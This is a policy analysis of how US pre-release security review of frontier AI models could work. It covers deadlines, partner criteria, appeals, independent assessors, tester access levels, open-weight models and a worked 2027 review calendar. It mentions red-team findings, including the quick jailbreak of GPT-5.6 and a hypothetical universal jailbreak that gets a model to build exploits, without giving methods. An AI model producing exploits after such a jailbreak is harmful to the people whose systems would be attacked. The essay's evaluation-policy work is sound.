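Under delay by default, an understaffed office could stop a release by doing nothing, without any official signing a decision. Every slow review would also hold up a developer, even if it found no fault. Suppose an extra two weeks of testing would reveal a serious fault in one model out of 50. Holding back all 50 would add up to 100 weeks of delay for each fault caught. That might be worth it for a fault that lets criminals shut down hospitals, but not for one the developer could repair on its own servers the day after launch.

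A better rule would depend on why the time ran out. If the government hadn't finished testing, the model would go to the next stage. If testers had found a serious fault and described it in writing, the office could hold the model for one more fixed period. To stop the release for longer, the government would need to use a legal power, and a named official would have to give reasons.

OpenAI said on 26 June that it was working with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases", but it has said little since about how that process would work. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) is OpenAI's most detailed public statement since GPT‑6 Astra's launch. It asks Congress for mandatory rules, common tests and independent assessment, but does not specify a review period or criteria for choosing partners. OpenAI's most specific proposal on timing is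 still the missed-deadline rule in the June blueprint.

### One office that can answer

A developer should be able to get the government's answer from one office. Under the order, the Treasury leads the work on early access together with the defence and homeland security departments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The NSA Director decides whether a model is covered after consulting at least three other offices, according to IAPS. In June, OpenAI had to deal with two White House offices and the Commerce Secretary. On launch day, Altman said OpenAI had been planning open access, according to the Center for American Progress.

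The office wouldn't need to do all the testing itself. It would collect the other agencies' views by a fixed date and send one letter. For the letter to be reliable, an agency that missed that date could not object later using evidence it already had, though it could still bring new evidence.

Dean Ball, the former administration adviser, argues in comments reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* (2026) that the way to keep testing from becoming a licensing system is to have a civilian agency do it, mostly in unclassified form. The government would reply that the NSA knows things about cyberattacks that a civilian agency does not. Both concerns could be met if a civilian office gave the answer and the NSA supplied it with results.

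Khan notes that using classified intelligence and secure government computers to evaluate models requires security clearances and data-sharing arrangements that don't yet exist in usable form. Until they do, the civilian office might have to relay an NSA verdict without understanding it.

### Partner criteria, reasons and appeals

The order gives no criteria for trusted partners, so the Federation of American Scientists, a research and policy group, proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publish some in consultation with the NSA and CISA. Organisations would qualify based on what they do, such as maintaining an operating system or running part of the electricity grid.

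Companies would adapt to published criteria. This is useful when the criterion is something like fixing serious flaws within two weeks, because a company can meet it only by getting better at defense. A criterion that a company can meet by writing a policy document is easier to abuse.

Published criteria would make it much harder for officials to pick a political ally with no role in defence, but would not settle which qualified organisations get in. If 400 qualify for 20 places, officials still have plenty of room for favouritism unless they must also follow a rule for choosing among them. The rule might rank applicants by how many people depend on their software, and reserve a few places for small organisations that would always rank low.

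Written reasons and an appeal process would fix the worst feature of the order against Anthropic, which came without an explanation and could be formally contested only through a lawsuit. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the five Democratic senators who wrote to the administration in August also asked what appeal or remediation process developers would have, and whether independent experts would help make decisions.

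A court case can last longer than a model is useful, so the first appeal would have to be quick. A small panel of technical experts who had no part in the tests could decide within a week, with classified evidence in a separate annex. Court review could follow, and the Center for American Progress also suggests giving Congress the power to override a restriction.

An appeal can be useful even in a voluntary process, because developers may not feel free to leave. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warns that companies could come to feel they have to comply with the review period and the partner stage. As that pressure grows, a developer gains less from its formal right to refuse.

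### Protecting the model

Developers will give fuller access to testers they trust with it. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the order makes the government's access subject to "confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection" and to limits on use and disclosure. Testers often get versions with fewer safeguards, so someone who stole a tester's account could do more with it than with a customer's.

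*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes some less obvious risks of giving evaluators access. An evaluator can use a model's log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible next token, to work out details of its size and design. An evaluator who works for several developers may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

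They think ordinary precautions can deal with most of this. A developer can let evaluators examine a model's internals through a controlled interface without handing over the weights. It can also set accounts to expire automatically, log everything the evaluators do, and provide reading rooms for the most sensitive documents. Other industries already do this for auditors.

The process would also need a rule on whether the NSA can keep a flaw secret after a developer's model has revealed it. A summary of that rule could be public without helping attackers.

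### Assessors who do not set the standard

The Federation of American Scientists' main criticism of the order is that the NSA Director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. If the standard is badly designed, nobody outside has the access and expertise to notice. The criticism slightly overstates the director's role, since the Treasury and CISA also work on the benchmark, but the NSA still helps write it and makes the final decision on which models meet it.

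The group wants the Defense Department to designate federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, are private organisations that work for the government under long-term contracts. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Federal agencies with the right clearances would still make the final decision.

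This would do more to fix the developers' conflict of interest than the government's. The centres would be independent of OpenAI and Anthropic, but the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would designate them. The group counts the centres' existing relationships with these agencies as an advantage, because the centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff. A developer in a dispute with the Pentagon, as Anthropic was, could reasonably see those relationships as a disadvantage. Publishing the assessors' disagreements with the NSA, or at least the number of them, would show whether the assessors were willing to disagree.

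The proposal is modelled on FedRAMP, the programme that checks whether cloud services are secure enough for federal agencies. In its traditional route, an agency has to sponsor the company, and reviewers check extensive documentation by hand, according to Mondaq's *FedRAMP Proposes Updates To Authorization Process* (2026). Companies complained that this was too slow and expensive. *FedRAMP Issues Final Proposed Changes To Cloud Authorization Process* (Maynard, 2026) reported in January that the programme had spent a year developing a more automated route. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reported the first company to complete that route at roughly the old "moderate" level in November.

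FedRAMP therefore offers only mixed support for adding assessors. A cloud company waiting for FedRAMP can also still sell to everyone except the government, whereas a frontier developer in review would be holding back its whole launch. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that assessors would add time and cost, but thinks both are manageable because the centres already have their contracts and facilities. The assessors would have to work alongside the government's testers within the 30 days to avoid creating a second queue.

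FedRAMP also makes cloud companies pay for their own assessors, a conflict of interest that the proposal avoids. Khan similarly suggests that, with only about five frontier laboratories to assess, a government-run service could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. She also notes that OpenAI wants the testing centre to develop its methods with the companies it measures, which would again involve companies in their own assessment.

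The main proposals differ most over who has the last word.

| Proposal | Who assesses the model | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists | Federally funded research centres | Federal agencies with clearances, on whether a model is covered |
| OpenAI's June blueprint | CAISI | The developer, because CAISI cannot block a release |
| Anthropic's June framework | A testing regime like the one for aircraft | The government, which can block or reverse a deployment |
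| Toh and Jain | Independent bodies such as national AI safety institutes | The same bodies, on who may use models of each kind |

### How much testers can see, and for how long

Thirty days of testing can be thorough or superficial, depending on what the testers may do. Charnock and colleagues divide access into three levels.

| Level | What evaluators get | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|
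| AL1 | Black-box access (they send requests and read the answers) and minimal information | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box access (also some of the model's internals, such as log-probabilities) and substantial information | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box access (all the internals, and the ability to train the model further) and comprehensive information | A step change, or a release decision that depends on the results |

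The information might include the developer's own test results, what the model was trained on, and how its safeguards work. Sacks describes the order as applying only to step changes, so its reviews should normally be at AL3 on this scale, although the order sets no minimum level.

The European rules are also vague about this. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. The code explains "appropriate" with phrases such as "best practice" and "the state of the art". Charnock and colleagues match their three levels to those phrases, but this is their own interpretation, and they expect the standards to change. The code gives no number of days that would settle a disagreement between a developer and an evaluator.

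Britain's AI Security Institute gets early access through cooperation with developers, so its access varies. The Institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The Institute quickly jailbroke GPT‑5.6, for which OpenAI gave it unusually full access, which suggests that good access can make up for limited time in some kinds of test. The arrangement is weak because a developer can offer less next time without breaking any rule.

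Other tests need time, however good the access is. Sol succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts at the institute's simulated network attack, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 93% for its success rate, so the model might be an unreliable attacker or a very dependable one. Four times as many attempts at the same success rate, or 28 successes in 40, would roughly halve the width of the interval, to about 54% to 83%.

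Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators' time with a model ranges from none before release to more than 20 business days. The order's maximum of 30 calendar days, or about 21 business days, barely reaches the top of that range. A developer in a hurry might prefer to offer deeper access for a shorter period, which would often be a good trade-off. The choice should go on the record, because a clean result after five days of black-box testing is much weaker evidence than one after a month at AL3.

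### Exit conditions and public notice

Before they see any results, officials and the developer should agree on the conditions for ending each stage. OpenAI published no such conditions for GPT‑5.6. The conditions should also match the stage's purpose. A stage meant to give defenders time to patch should have a minimum length, while one meant to test safeguards should continue until the tests produce a result.

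A public notice would let outsiders check the process afterwards. It would list who had access and when, which tests the assessors ran, at what access level, and what the developer changed. The developer might have to delay publishing some of these facts, because a notice in the middle of the review would reveal its launch plans to rivals, and details of a jailbreak should stay secret until it is fixed. The partners' names are less sensitive than they seem, since Anthropic named its 11 main partners on the day it announced Project Glasswing.

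Developers would write much of the notice, and they might leave out anything embarrassing. Khan raises this concern about OpenAI's proposed transparency reports, from which a company could withhold anything that touched on security, trade secrets or proprietary information. She argues that such a system needs a fixed list of things to report, someone to settle disputes about what a company may withhold, and a complete confidential copy held by a regulator. The regulator could then check that the public version was a fair summary.

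After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies that signed its AI accord had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The same auditors could check release notices, though the milestones don't include this.

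### Small developers and open weights

Lehane says OpenAI wants rules based on capability, and also wants them to apply only to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier. Today the two descriptions cover nearly the same companies. But if a small company built a specialised model that was exceptionally good at hacking, only a rule based on capability would cover it.

Capability is a better basis for review than company size, because a model's danger to a hospital doesn't depend on how large its developer is. But a review costs a start-up proportionally more than it costs a large company. Khan compares OpenAI's audit and evaluation requirements to a tollbooth for new companies trying to reach the frontier, and says the effect will depend on where the threshold lies and who pays. If the government paid the assessors and published the procedure, small and large developers would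 face the same wait, and the process would be more predictable.

Lehane also warns against frontier safety policy becoming "open-weights policy by another name", and says most open models compete on cost, control and speed. A capability trigger would not apply to those models. An open-weight model that does meet the trigger, as GLM‑5.3 arguably would have, is a harder case because its developer can't withdraw it once people have downloaded it. Release by default when the time limit expires is reasonable for a model on the developer's own servers, but much harder to defend for an open-weight model.

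Open models would also need a different partner stage. Weights given to 20 partners could leak from any of them, so the developer would do better to host the model itself until the stage ended.

Toh and Jain would also require a model's safeguards to survive an attempt to train them away before the model leaves early access for open release. Since anyone with the weights can easily remove safety training, a strict version of this test would effectively ban open-weight frontier models. Toh and Jain accept that result. Someone who thinks open models help defenders more than attackers would reject it, and no procedural rule can settle that disagreement.

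### Allied governments

The order leaves open whether allied testers, such as Britain's institute, must wait until the US government's review ends. The simplest solution is to class them as assessors and let them test during the same 30 days if they meet the same security rules. The US office would then see a second team's results before it answered. It would also have to deal with disagreements, and each extra team would add more accounts to protect.

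A developer that has signed the EU code must also give European evaluators enough time. If the US government used the whole month before the partner stage and that stage lasted only a few days, the developer might have to delay its European launch or give evaluators less time than the code calls for. A partner stage of several weeks would leave enough time for both the US government and the European evaluators.

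Other countries want to use these models as well as test them. Reddy's *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* treats the US order as a question of AI sovereignty, a country's control over the AI it depends on. Choosing partners by their function would help a little, because a European company that maintains widely used software would qualify on the same terms as an American one, unless officials added a nationality rule.

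### A worked calendar

Suppose that in early 2027 a developer has a new model that is much better at finding software flaws. The process gives the government 14 days to decide whether the model is covered and 30 days to test it. The partners then have it for 45 days, less time than many defenders would want. If testers document a serious fault, the office can extend its review once, by up to 14 days.

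Under this plan, the developer would ask for a decision on 16 February, the testers would start on 3 March, the partners would get the model on 2 April, and the public launch would be on 17 May. But on day 20 of the review, the testers find a universal jailbreak that gets the model to build working exploits.

| Date in 2027 | Day of the review | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 16 February | | The developer reports that the model meets the public trigger |
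| Tuesday 2 March | | The office confirms that the model is covered, and both sides sign the exit conditions |
| Wednesday 3 March | 1 | Testers get a working model at AL3, and the clock starts |
| Monday 22 March | 20 | Testers find the jailbreak and tell the developer the same day |
| Wednesday 24 March | 22 | The office sends a written finding that says what would count as a fix |
| Wednesday 31 March | 29 | The developer delivers new safeguards |
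| Thursday 1 April | 30 | The review would have ended, but the office extends it to 15 April at the latest |
| Friday 9 April | 38 | The new safeguards pass the retest |
| Monday 12 April | | Partners get the model |
| Thursday 27 May | | The public launch takes place, and the notice appears |

The jailbreak delays the launch by 10 days, so the whole process takes 100 days instead of 90. Even 90 days is longer than the 56 days between the public launch of GPT‑5.6 and the first release of GPT‑6 Astra, so a developer that sent every update through the process would soon have several models waiting. The calendar is workable only if the trigger limits the process to step changes.

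The extension would exceed the executive order's 30 days. The developer could agree to it in advance as part of a voluntary arrangement, or the president could amend the order. Without the extension, the testers would have had one day to check the new safeguards. Under OpenAI's missed-deadline rule, the partners could then have received a model with a repair that nobody outside the company had finished testing.

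The retest needs a numerical pass threshold. For example, if the written finding requires the jailbreak to work less than 1% of the time, with 95% confidence, the rule of three gives about 300 attempts without a success. One success in 300 would raise the upper bound to about 1.6%, and the testers would then need about 475 attempts in total, with no second success, to bring it back under 1%. They should also vary the wording, because repeating the same attack 300 times would test only one version of it.

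Stopping one jailbreak doesn't show that there are no others, but most models would probably fail a test that required experts to find none. Vetted partners could start work once the known attack stopped working, while a new team spent the next six weeks looking for others. A stricter condition can wait until the public launch on 27 May, for example that an expert team needs at least 40 hours to find another jailbreak.

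If the model fails that second test, the developer could block more of its cyber abilities in the public version or postpone the launch. If the developer insists on launching, the government has to decide whether the danger justifies a binding order, and defend any order it issues in court.

The developer might also dispute the original finding, as Anthropic did in June. The developer could appeal on Friday 26 March and get an answer by Friday 2 April, while its engineers kept working on the fix. If the panel agreed with the appeal, the partners could start on Monday 5 April, three days later than planned.

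The notice on 27 May would record that testers found a serious weakness on 22 March and that the fix passed testing on 9 April, without describing the attack. If the developer had abandoned the model instead, it would have no launch to announce and a strong incentive not to disclose the weakness. The rules should require a notice in that case too, perhaps six months later, because a register that listed only released models would make every review look like a success.
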